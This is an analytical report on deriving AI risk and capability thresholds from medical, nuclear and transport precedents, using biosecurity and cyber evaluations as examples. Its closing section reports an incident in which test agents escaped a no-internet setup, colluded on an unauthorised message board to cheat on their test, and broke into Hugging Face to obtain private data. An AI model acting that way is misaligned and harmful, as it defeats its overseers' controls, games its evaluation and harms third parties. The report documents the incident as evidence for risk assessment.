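A test like this is of little use for the worst harms. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would be 10,000 times as bad as adding safeguards needlessly, which puts the threshold at about 0.01%. A pass divides the odds of danger by only 4.5, so it could justify leaving out the safeguards only if the chance of danger was already below about 1 in 2,200. With a threshold this low, the developer should add the safeguards whatever the test result, and save the test for decisions where acting needlessly would do more harm, such as cancelling a release.

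### Three quantities that people call baseline risk

Discussions of AI risk use "base rate" and "baseline risk" to mean at least three things. The first is the prior probability that a model is dangerous, which is p in the formulas above. The second is the background risk, the yearly probability of the harm in a world without AI. The third is the set of tools people already have, which determines how much of their success is attributed to the model.

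Different base rates are easy to confuse. The rarity of biological attacks describes the background risk and is little evidence about what a new model can do, so it doesn't show that the model is probably harmless. It affects B, since there may be less harm to prevent if few people ever attempt an attack. A lower B would raise the threshold for action without changing the probability that the model has the ability.

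The same percentage increase in risk does more harm when the background risk is higher. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would cost many more lives than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths, because heart attacks kill far more people. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues give two figures for existing harm. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, while total damage worldwide is estimated at about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a developer decides that its model may add at most $1 billion a year, it can allow a 6% increase on the FBI's figure but only 0.2% on the global one, so the capability threshold would be much stricter with the global figure. Anterola and colleagues prefer the global figure because reported losses leave out most of the harm.

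The choice of tool baseline can determine whether a model crosses the limit. Suppose 100 readers a year try to cheat at the crossword, and the newspaper will accept one extra stolen prize a year. With a dictionary, 1% of them succeed, compared with 3% using last year's chatbot and 3.5% using the new model. The new model adds 2.5 prizes relative to the dictionary, which is over the limit, but only half a prize relative to the chatbot. If 1,000 readers tried to cheat, it would add five prizes even relative to the chatbot, and would cross the limit on either comparison.

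*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. European transport regulators apply a similar principle, known by the French acronym GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. This works well when a new train replaces an old one, but a new AI model is often available alongside the old ones, so the total risk can grow even if each model adds only a little.

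Koessler and colleagues also warn that if developers count models that competitors are expected to release, every company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Comparing a model with today's tools shows what one release changes, while a comparison with a world before AI shows how much risk the industry has added in total. A developer could set a limit for each comparison, and should say which one it is using.

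### Events with no track record

All of these quantities are frequencies, and estimating a frequency requires deciding which cases to count. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Of the six models that attempted the simulated network attack, only the two from April 2026 could complete it. The frequency is therefore a third if the class is all six models, 100% if it is only the April models, and zero if it is only the earlier ones. The next model resembles the April models most, but that class has only two members.

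The problem is worse for a harm that has never happened. Fifty years without an event are compatible with a yearly probability as high as 6%. Showing from history alone that the probability is below 1 in 100,000 a year would take about 300,000 years without an event. A wider class of events includes more cases, but they are less alike. For an AI-assisted biological attack, the estimate could vary greatly depending on whether one counts all attempted biological attacks, all terrorism or all epidemics.

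Other industries have this difficulty too. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, says that the risks of rare, severe accidents are usually more uncertain and that historical experience of them is limited. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) therefore asks operators of complex plants to estimate the probability of an accident from the failures that could lead to it, and to provide evidence about the engineering. Some of these failures, such as those of pumps and valves, happen often enough for engineers to count. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harms, and expert forecasts have to fill the remaining gaps.

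### Deriving a capability threshold from a limit on harm

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, then uses risk models to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit without safeguards.

In the crossword example, the newspaper accepts one extra stolen prize a year and 100 readers try to cheat, so a model reaches the capability threshold if it raises their success rate by one percentage point. The same limit can also give the 1 in 20 tolerance used earlier. If a capable model would lead to 20 stolen prizes and the newspaper accepts an expected loss of one, the developer can release a model without safeguards if its chance of being capable is below 1 in 20.

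Anyone choosing a risk limit first has to say what it covers. Koessler and colleagues list the kinds of harm, the period, the territory and the type of causation, such as whether to include people who lose their jobs to AI. A narrower scope needs a stricter limit. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, which were explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. Similarly, an AI company that accepted a risk of 1 in 100,000 for each of four dangers would accept about 4 in 100,000 overall, and five such companies would together accept about 20 in 100,000.

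The proposal would put different dangers on one scale. Without it, a company might set its cyber threshold at a much higher level of risk than its biological one without noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But the limit gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that no single assessor can steer the final figure.

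They also want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own estimates say is too lax if it had good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability was very beneficial. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but the company will be tempted to overrule them only when they call for a stricter threshold. It would help if companies had to publish each case in which they overruled an estimate.

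OpenAI's framework shows how far practice is from the proposal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 20% for defining a risk tolerance. The framework earned partial credit for its definition of severe harm but did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition.

### Risk criteria from other industries

Several industries already have numerical limits and targets that a company could borrow. The table gives ONR's current targets and limits that Koessler and colleagues collected from elsewhere.

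| Setting | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | No separate figure |
| British nuclear sites | Death of a given person in an accident | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| British nuclear sites | Accidents killing 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
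| Dutch nuclear sites | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion a year | No separate figure |
| British transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

In Britain, the two figures divide risks into three regions. ONR regards a risk in the top region as unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances, and seldom spends effort on reducing one in the bottom region. Most nuclear activities fall in between. Operators there must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten, a figure put forward at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Most of the numbers are guidance for inspectors, not legal limits. HSE's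 *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes the same three regions for sites that handle dangerous chemicals. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".)

Regulators mostly agree on the acceptable risk to one person, which many set at one in a million a year, but their limits for large accidents vary much more. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Part of this variation reflects different judgments about how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. The Dutch rule divides the acceptable probability by 100 each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, so it treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as much worse than ten with 100 each.

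Few of these figures came from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had reviewed the limits used elsewhere and copied them. Others looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, or at a competing technology, as American nuclear regulators did with coal. Shipping regulators were an exception. They took the ratio of benefit to deaths in aviation, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied it to ships. For AI, revenue would be a poor measure because much of the benefit may come from scientific advances that the developer is not paid for.

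Limits like these would be extremely strict if applied to AI. Suppose a developer adopted the British nuclear limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for an incident with at least 100 deaths, and one group attempted an attack on that scale every ten years. The model could then raise the group's chance of success by at most 1 in 10,000. Even if nobody succeeded without the model, showing that the increase was that small would take about 30,000 failed attempts with it, which is more than any trial will ever include. The developer would instead have to rely on its risk model, or on safeguards strong enough to make the capability hard to access.

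### When the inputs are unknown

Nobody knows what numbers to put into these calculations. Nixon and colleagues think the same problem kept doctors from using the original formula, which requires them to assign a value to every outcome in advance. They rearrange the formula to start from the probability p that action is needed. Acting is right if failing to act when needed would be at least (1 − p) / p times as bad as acting needlessly. At a probability of 20%, it would have to be at least four times as bad.

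Their example is a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms. She has about a 6% chance of developing an infection, so antibiotics make sense only if leaving her untreated would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They doubt it would be and recommend waiting. If experts gave a model a 2% chance of being able to help a novice build a biological weapon, the ratio would be 49 to 1. Many people who could not quantify the harm of either mistake would still be confident that missing a dangerous model is more than 49 times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one.

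The same approach works for base rates. With the pass-or-fail test described above and a tolerance of 5%, a developer needs to know only whether the share of dangerous models is above or below 19%. If every plausible estimate is between 1% and 10%, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

Anterola and colleagues put bounds on their estimate for cyberattacks in a similar way. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of gross harm a year. They compare this with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from California's law, though the law applies it to single incidents rather than yearly totals. The estimate rises and falls with the figure for worldwide damage, but even at the lowest figure, $100 billion, the added harm would be about $14 billion, still above the reference level. If only vetted customers had access, the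 result would depend on the damage figure. The added harm would be below the reference level at the low and middle estimates, and near the top it would be too close to that level to tell which is larger.

This is weaker than it sounds because the range covers only one input. Anterola and colleagues assumed the number of extra attacks and the effect of restricting access, and their main figure ignores any help that AI gives to defenders. In a separate check, they found that about $18 billion would remain if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from common attacks such as phishing.

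When there is too little evidence even to set bounds, as with biological weapons, one approach is robust decision making, which Ziosi and colleagues describe. In this method, which comes from climate and disaster planning, planners test each option against many possible futures and prefer one that does tolerably well in most of them. It has had little testing on frontier AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes another approach, combining uncertain inputs in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities.

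ONR's numerical targets cover accidents. It does not use numerical risk estimates for deliberate attacks, because an "intelligent adversary" plans around the defences. Instead, it relies on the government's assessment of threats, the attractiveness and vulnerability of targets, and the possible consequences. Much of what frontier developers test for, namely weapons and cyberattacks, also involves deliberate harm. If a developer blocks one route, attackers may switch to another, so last year's frequency of attacks would be a poor guide to next year's.

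Nuclear limits are therefore a doubtful precedent for these thresholds, even though advocates of risk thresholds often cite them. A developer could avoid having to predict how often attackers will try by assuming that an attack will be attempted and setting a limit on its chance of success. It would still need to judge how capable the attackers are.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Setting C and B requires judgments that better data would not settle, such as how to compare deaths with delayed medicines, how much weight to give future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues accept that people will disagree about these judgments, but they point out that AI companies already make them, without stating them, every time they release a model. They think regulators should set the limits, since much of the harm would fall on people who have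 no say in a company's decisions.

British regulators treated the choice of risk limits as a question for the public as well as for engineers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first set out its approach for nuclear power and later applied it to other major industrial risks. It warned that the same limits need not apply everywhere, because people accept some risks more readily than others. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that the consultation on extending the approach beyond nuclear power drew more than 150 responses, most of them favourable. The people who reply to such consultations are not a cross-section of the public, but they could at least see the numbers and object to them.

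A tolerance for dangerous models can be challenged in the same way. A developer that publishes a figure of 5% is saying that missing a dangerous model would be 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. A legislator who thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad can argue that the figure should be about 0.1%.

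## Thresholds drawn from a reference population

A reference interval requires only measurements of a suitable group, not estimates of costs, harms or base rates. AI developers do something similar when they compare a model's test score with the scores of human experts, novices or earlier models.

### How laboratories set a reference interval

The standard procedure is in EP28-A3c, a guideline that two professional bodies issued in 2008 under the name C28-A3. As Ozarda explains in *Reference intervals*, the laboratory first has to define whose results it wants, usually those of healthy people. Health has no universal definition, so the laboratory uses a questionnaire, and sometimes an examination, to exclude people whose illnesses or habits could distort the result. It also fixes the conditions of measurement, such as whether people fast beforehand and how staff store the samples.

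Suppose the newspaper wants to know what beginners can do without AI. It recruits 120 adults who have never finished a cryptic crossword, excludes anyone who has seen the fifty clues, and gives everyone a dictionary and one evening. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The 2.5th percentile is at rank 0.025 × (120 + 1), or about 3, and the 97.5th is at rank 0.975 × (120 + 1), or about 118. If the 3rd score is 2 clues and the 118th is 19, the reference interval is 2 to 19.

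Another 120 beginners would give slightly different limits. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry therefore recommends giving each limit a 90% confidence interval, a range that would contain the population's true percentile in about nine out of ten such studies. For 120 people, the interval for the lower limit runs from the 1st score to the 7th, and the interval for the upper limit runs from the 114th to the 120th. If the 114th beginner solved 16 clues and the 120th solved 27, the true upper limit for beginners is probably between 16 and 27.

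The minimum of 120 people follows from this last step. The chance that all 120 score below the true 97.5th percentile is 0.975¹²⁰, or 4.8%. A 90% interval allows a 5% chance of error on each side, so the highest score is just high enough to serve as the upper end. With 100 people the chance would be 8%, and no score in the sample would be high enough. A laboratory can calculate the limits from as few as 39 people by taking the lowest and highest results, but it then cannot estimate how far off they may be. A more recent protocol for studies across several laboratories specifies at least 500 people per country.

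Laboratories also check for outliers. A common rule drops an extreme result if the gap between it and the next one is more than a third of the whole range. If the next-best score was 20 clues, a beginner who solved 27 would stay in, but someone who solved 45 would be dropped and is probably not a beginner.

Subgroups that differ enough need separate reference intervals. In *Indirect methods for reference interval determination*, Jones, Haeckel and colleagues (2019) list several criteria for splitting a group. These include one subgroup having a standard deviation more than 1.5 times that of another, or more than 4.1% of a subgroup falling outside a limit that should exclude 2.5%. Each subgroup then needs its own 120 people.

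Most laboratories cannot recruit hundreds of volunteers for every test, so they borrow intervals from manufacturers or other laboratories. To check a borrowed interval, a laboratory tests 20 healthy local people and may adopt the interval if no more than two fall outside it. If three or more do, the laboratory tests another 20 and applies the same rule. This check is lenient, since an interval that excludes 15% of healthy local people instead of 5% would still pass on the first or second attempt about 65% of the time.

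A laboratory can avoid recruiting people by using results from routine care, an "indirect" method that Jones and colleagues encourage. Some of those results come from sick people, so statisticians look for the bell-shaped cluster that healthy people form in the middle of the data and give little weight to the extremes. Jones and colleagues consider 1,000 people a small sample for this purpose and 10,000 a large one. They advise keeping only one result per patient, because doctors retest sick people more often. The method is riskier when the disease is common, or when sick and healthy people have similar results.

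### What a percentile leaves out

Each interval excludes 5% of healthy people, so 64% of healthy people who take 20 independent tests will have at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Only high scores matter for a dangerous capability, which reduces the false alarm rate on each test to 2.5%. Even so, about 40% of harmless models would set off at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests. Real tests partly measure the same things, so the true figure would be lower.

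A percentile also doesn't measure harm. If the newspaper had recruited its beginners in a town where everyone plays word games, the upper limit might have been 25 instead of 19, and the prize would have been no safer. The limit would also rise if beginners improved over the years.

Doctors do use one population percentile for urgent decisions. Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. Since 2000, the international definition of a heart attack has relied on a troponin level above the 99th percentile of a reference population. By the same calculation as before, a laboratory needs about 300 people to estimate this percentile, instead of 120, and only two of them will have results above the limit. Men tend to have higher levels than women, and setting a separate limit for each sex doubles the number of people needed.

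The 99th percentile is useful for troponin because healthy people have very little of it in their blood, and patients with chest pain whose levels are even slightly raised go on to have more heart attacks and deaths. That may be why troponin is on Ceriotti and Henny's short list of tests with a properly justified decision limit, even though the limit comes from people without heart disease.

Doctors do not diagnose a heart attack from the percentile alone, because one healthy person in a hundred is above the limit, as are many people with kidney disease or heart failure. They also look for a level that rises or falls between blood samples, and for signs that the heart is short of blood, such as chest pain or changes on an electrocardiogram. A developer could similarly use a population limit as a reason to examine a model more closely. But the developer would still have no equivalent of the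 patient studies to show that models above the limit lead to worse outcomes.

### Experts as the reference population

The best-known human baseline for a dangerous capability comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) of 2025. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, helped create it. The test has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. An answer is scored as correct only if it includes every correct option and no incorrect ones.

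Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise, according to Time, and eWeek reported that they had internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the experts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%.

The experts' average looks low partly because the scoring is strict. Someone who judges each option correctly 75% of the time would get a five-option question fully right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

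Models have improved considerably since then. SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, above the score of every expert who had taken the test. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for GPT-5.5's successor. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 58% for that model and 59% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Models that anyone can download score almost as high. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists scores of about 50% to 56% for several of them on a text-only version with 107 questions, though scores on the two versions may not be comparable.

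Anthropic considers a VCT score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. All the 2026 models mentioned above score more than twice that, so the cut-off no longer distinguishes between them.

The average was also an odd choice if the aim was to detect expert ability. If experts' scores are roughly symmetrical, about half of experts score below the average and would fail a test for the ability they have. A reference interval for experts would start at their 2.5th percentile, so a model would enter the expert range well before reaching the average. A developer looking for exceptional ability would set its cut-off near the top of the range.

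Anthropic sets higher cut-offs on a test it uses for its threshold for new weapons. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, asked 57 people to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and to design better ones. The participants came from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic's two cut-offs are the 75th percentile of their scores and the best score. On average, Claude Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th percentile in both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human at prediction. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

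Both cut-offs are imprecise because they come from only 57 people. A 90% confidence interval for the 75th percentile runs from roughly the 37th score to the 49th, counting up from the lowest. The best of 57 people is typically at about the 98th percentile of the population they come from, but could plausibly be between the 95th and the 99.9th. These ranges assume a random sample, and the job candidates were not randomly sampled.

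### Judging the baselines by the clinical standard

In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that models outperform people. They turned their recommendations into a checklist for designing a baseline, recruiting and testing people, and analysing and reporting the results.

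McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a related standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts. They want developers to describe the baseline participants and how they were recruited, report statistics on their performance, explain any differences from the test the model took, and say how participants were motivated to do their best. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Citing Wei and colleagues, they object that some reports call a model "above human average" without defining the level of expertise. A similar objection applies to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, which gives the 22.1% average without the number of experts or the spread of their scores.

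The right reference population depends on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing models with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, which suits the question of whether AI has reached a human level in general. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for known weapons concern people with basic technical training, so those people are the natural reference population. A model that scores above nearly all of them knows things they don't, even if it scores well below experts.

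Samples are often far smaller than 120. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) describes a climate-science test whose human baseline came from three non-experts. The number of questions each person answers also matters. SecureBio often gives experts only part of a test. On one of its other biology tests, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Even an expert who answers 20 questions, with a 22% chance of getting each one right, could easily score anywhere from 10% to 35%.

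Beating everyone in a small sample is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If a model beats all 30 experts in a sample, up to about 10% of such experts could still outperform it.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, controlled the test conditions more carefully. It recruited 24 experts, paid them to read up on their field for 4 to 16 hours, and gave them the same time limit, computing power and AI coding assistant as the models. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The baseline therefore depends on how many experts attempted the task. The better of two people is on average at the 67th percentile of their population, and the best of five is at the 83rd.

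Conditions were less equal in the RNA task. People had two to three hours, while models had two hours of tool use and a limit on how much text they could process. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is. The participants probably tried hard, since they were applying for jobs. But Dyno has collected their scores since 2018, and the software they could use has changed a great deal since then. Jones and colleagues would want evidence that the population had stayed stable.

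Unlike blood donors, models may also have encountered the test in training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a score can overstate a model's ability if the questions resemble its training data. The RNA sequences are unpublished, which largely removes this problem.

When a clinical laboratory changes its method, it has to check that the old reference interval still applies. After Anthropic recently updated its version of the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic considers the two versions equivalent and the differences unimportant, and it kept the 22.1% cut-off. The change makes no practical difference for scores this far above the cut-off, but it would matter for a model close to it.

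### Earlier models as the reference population

Developers can avoid recruiting people by comparing a new model with existing ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) does this for a coding model, which it places at or below similar open models. This resembles the indirect method in medicine, but the sample is tiny and the models are closely related. The indirect method also assumes that a large healthy group can be distinguished in the data, whereas nobody can assume that most recent models are harmless.

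As with uplift, the result depends on what the model is compared with. A new open model that scored 53% on the text-only VCT would be ordinary among the models in Reflection AI's comparison but would look exceptional next to the virologists of 2025.

Medicine has a closer parallel for developers that compare a model with their own previous one. Ozarda describes "individual" reference intervals, which use a patient's earlier results as the baseline. They are most useful when results vary much less within one person than between people, because a change can then be significant for that patient while staying inside the population's interval. But the earlier samples must come from a time when the patient was in a steady state, and a series of models that improves with every release has no steady state. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem in its threshold for doubled AI progress by using the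 past rate of improvement as the baseline.

### From matching experts to being dangerous

Comparisons with experts influence decisions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains the company's strong safeguards partly by saying that the model can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. But a high score shows danger only if the test measures an ability that attackers need and lack, and the model can pass that ability on to them.

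A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* discusses a multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge that is easier than real laboratory work. A clear failure on this test would be good evidence that a model could not help a novice much in the laboratory. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81%, while experts with access to Google scored about 79%. The result therefore neither ruled out the danger nor established it. OpenAI had not reported the experts' score, so readers could not make this comparison.

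GPT-5.6 Sol has since outscored every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, so those tests can no longer rule out much for the strongest models. But these scores do not show that the model can replace an expert. SecureBio's scientists found that it gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

An expert-level score can indicate added risk even though experts already exist, because experts are scarce and most would refuse to help with misuse. Suppose only 300 people in the country can finish a prize puzzle in an evening, and one in a hundred of them would help someone cheat. A cheat then has to find one of three people. A model that is only as good as those experts, but answers anyone, removes that obstacle. Anthropic applies this reasoning in its threshold for new weapons, which depends on whether a model can substitute for the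 scarce expertise that is "currently the primary barrier".

The argument depends on expertise being the main barrier. If attackers mostly fail for lack of equipment, materials or practice, a model that supplies knowledge makes much less difference. The test also has to cover the expertise that is scarce. Few people may be able to answer difficult virology questions, but a team that hires a leading specialist also gets someone who can choose a promising approach and notice when a plan is failing. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 weakest in these areas.

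One exercise in Anthropic's system card tests scarcity more directly. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure.

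This suggests that the model made specialists less necessary for that task, though five teams is a very small sample. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how far apart specialists and generalists would have been without it.

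## Thresholds anchored to observed outcomes

A model can match experts on a test without anyone knowing how much harm its release would cause. Doctors connect test results to harm by measuring many people, recording who becomes ill, and treating those whose results carry enough risk. The thresholds for type 2 diabetes show how this works and how much it depends on counting cases properly.

### Setting the limits for diabetes

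Blood glucose varies smoothly from person to person, so researchers setting a diagnostic threshold for diabetes first have to choose an outcome to base it on. Diabetes damages the heart, kidneys, nerves and eyes, but heart disease has many other causes. Researchers have mostly used retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. It is the complication most specific to diabetes, and a photograph can reveal it before the patient loses any sight.

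The next step is to measure both the marker and the outcome in many people. *Glycemic thresholds for diabetes-specific retinopathy* (Colagiuri, Lee and colleagues, 2011) reports the DETECT-2 analysis, which pooled nine studies from five countries. It covered 44,623 people aged 20 to 79 whose retinal photographs were clear enough to grade. The data included fasting glucose for 41,411 of them, glucose two hours after a sugary drink for 21,334, and HbA1c for 28,010. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, and it reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. The analysis counted only moderate or worse retinopathy as specific to diabetes.

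They then plotted the prevalence of retinopathy against each marker. Retinopathy was rare below a fasting glucose of 6.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and below an HbA1c of 6.0%, and became more common above those levels. To find where prevalence began to rise markedly, the researchers sorted people into 20 equal groups. The marked rise began between 6.4 and 6.8 mmol/L for fasting glucose, between 6.3% and 6.7% for HbA1c, and between 9.8 and 10.6 mmol/L for two-hour glucose.

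Colagiuri and colleagues also looked for the single cut-off that best separated people with retinopathy from people without it. This gave 6.6 mmol/L for fasting glucose and 6.4% for HbA1c, in line with the plots. For two-hour glucose it gave 13.0 mmol/L, well above the range from the plot, so the data gave no clear limit for that marker. They concluded that 6.5% was a suitable limit for HbA1c and that the fasting limit could come down from 7.0 to 6.5 mmol/L.

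The last step is to weigh missed cases against false alarms. According to Diabetes on the Net's *Diagnosis of diabetes*, the international committee that proposed 6.5% in 2009 favored specificity over sensitivity, accepting some missed cases to avoid diagnosing healthy people. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the same figure in *Use of Glycated Haemoglobin (HbA1c) in the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus* (2011), adding that a lower result does not rule out diabetes and that people without symptoms need a second abnormal result before diagnosis. An AI developer more worried about missing a danger than raising a false alarm would choose a lower threshold from the same curve.

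In the studies that WHO reviewed, the best HbA1c cut-off for detecting retinopathy ranged from 5.7% to 7.6%, so the evidence did not determine a single threshold. WHO rated the evidence as moderate and left the fasting glucose limit at 7.0 mmol/L. After a 2005 meeting, it had rejected HbA1c as a diagnostic test because laboratories could not measure it accurately enough. In 2011 it accepted the test, but only where laboratories met international standards.

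### When the curve has no clear break

In 2008, Wong, Liew and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that they found no uniform glucose threshold for retinopathy. They examined data on 3,162 people near Sydney, 2,182 from across Australia and 6,079 from six American communities, as two of them described in Retina Today (2008). Retinopathy became more common above roughly 6.3 to 7.0 mmol/L in the Sydney group and above 7.1 to 7.8 in the wider Australian group. In the American group, it increased continuously with glucose.

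The existing glucose limit of 7.0 mmol/L identified only 54 of the 364 participants near Sydney who had retinopathy, a sensitivity of 15%. Among 1,903 of the Sydney participants who were followed for five years, new cases became more common as glucose rose, and no threshold appeared.

Older studies of Pima Indians and Egyptians had found sensitivities above 80%. But the older research behind the limit relied on direct eye examination or a single photograph, which covers only a small part of the retina. Retina Today estimates that this research understated retinopathy at low glucose levels by a factor of two to five. Some of the sharp break at 7.0 mmol/L may therefore have come from missing milder cases below it.

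Better photographs also show mild damage from other causes, such as high blood pressure, which is a good reason to count only moderate or worse retinopathy. DETECT-2, which Wong co-wrote, did so three years later. This probably explains part of the disagreement but cannot explain all of it, because the 2008 study found no clearer threshold for moderate retinopathy either.

Later research has supported the HbA1c limit but has not shown that it is right for everyone. Butler, English and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing type 2 diabetes using Hemoglobin A1c*, found retinopathy in 3.4% of people with an HbA1c below 6.0%, 2.3% of those between 6.0% and 6.4%, and 7.8% of those at 6.5% or above. The studies they pooled differed widely. Retinopathy was also more common in people over 55 and in African Americans after allowing for HbA1c, so people with the same HbA1c can have different risks. In Japan,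 *Thresholds of various glycemic measures for diagnosing diabetes* found that retinopathy rose steeply at an HbA1c of only 5.9% to 6.2%, though just 52 of its 2,681 participants had retinopathy.

A clear break in risk lets people agree on a limit even if they disagree about how much risk justifies acting. Suppose the risk of retinopathy jumps from 1% to 10% at a certain glucose level. One doctor thinks treatment is worthwhile above a 3% risk and another says 7%, but both will treat the same patients. If the risk instead climbs gradually from 1% to 10%, the two doctors would set different glucose limits.

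No natural break separates normal from high blood pressure. Pooled data on about a million adults, published in 2002, showed that in middle age the risk of dying from a stroke or heart disease roughly doubled with every 20 points of systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings), starting from as low as 115. Doctors could conclude that lower is better, but because drugs have side effects, they needed treatment trials to learn how far to lower it. In the SPRINT trial, published in 2015, researchers randomly assigned 9,361 people at raised risk of heart disease to a systolic target below 140 or below 120. The lower target cut major cardiovascular events by about a quarter but led to more fainting and kidney injury. Two years later, American guidelines lowered the definition of high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. European guidelines kept 140/90, although the same trial results were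 available.

Doctors still need a cutoff even when the curve is smooth. Two commentators on the 2008 study, quoted in Medical News Today, would rather combine glucose with other risk factors into a personal risk score, but they advised keeping the existing limit for now because patients will ask whether they have diabetes.

Nobody knows which shape the curve has for AI. It might have a break at the point where a model no longer needs an expert's help. For example, a model that completes 31 of the 32 steps in a network attack is of limited use to a criminal who cannot do the last one. But if models mostly make existing criminals faster, harm could rise smoothly with the models' ability, and the threshold would depend heavily on how much harm people will accept.

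### Incidents as follow-up evidence

To plot such a curve, a developer would need models with a range of test scores, a count of each model's opportunities to cause harm, and a record of what happened. The closest thing to an observed outcome so far is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with their safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online, broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test, and obtained some private data. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour between July 7 and July 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*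 (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, with roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The intrusion is good evidence that high scores on cyber tests reflect a real ability. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the attack should not have surprised anyone who had followed the tests. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company network, a task that would take human experts several days. OpenAI also concluded that abilities seen in testing apply in real settings. These results existed before the attack, although warning signs are easier to find in hindsight.

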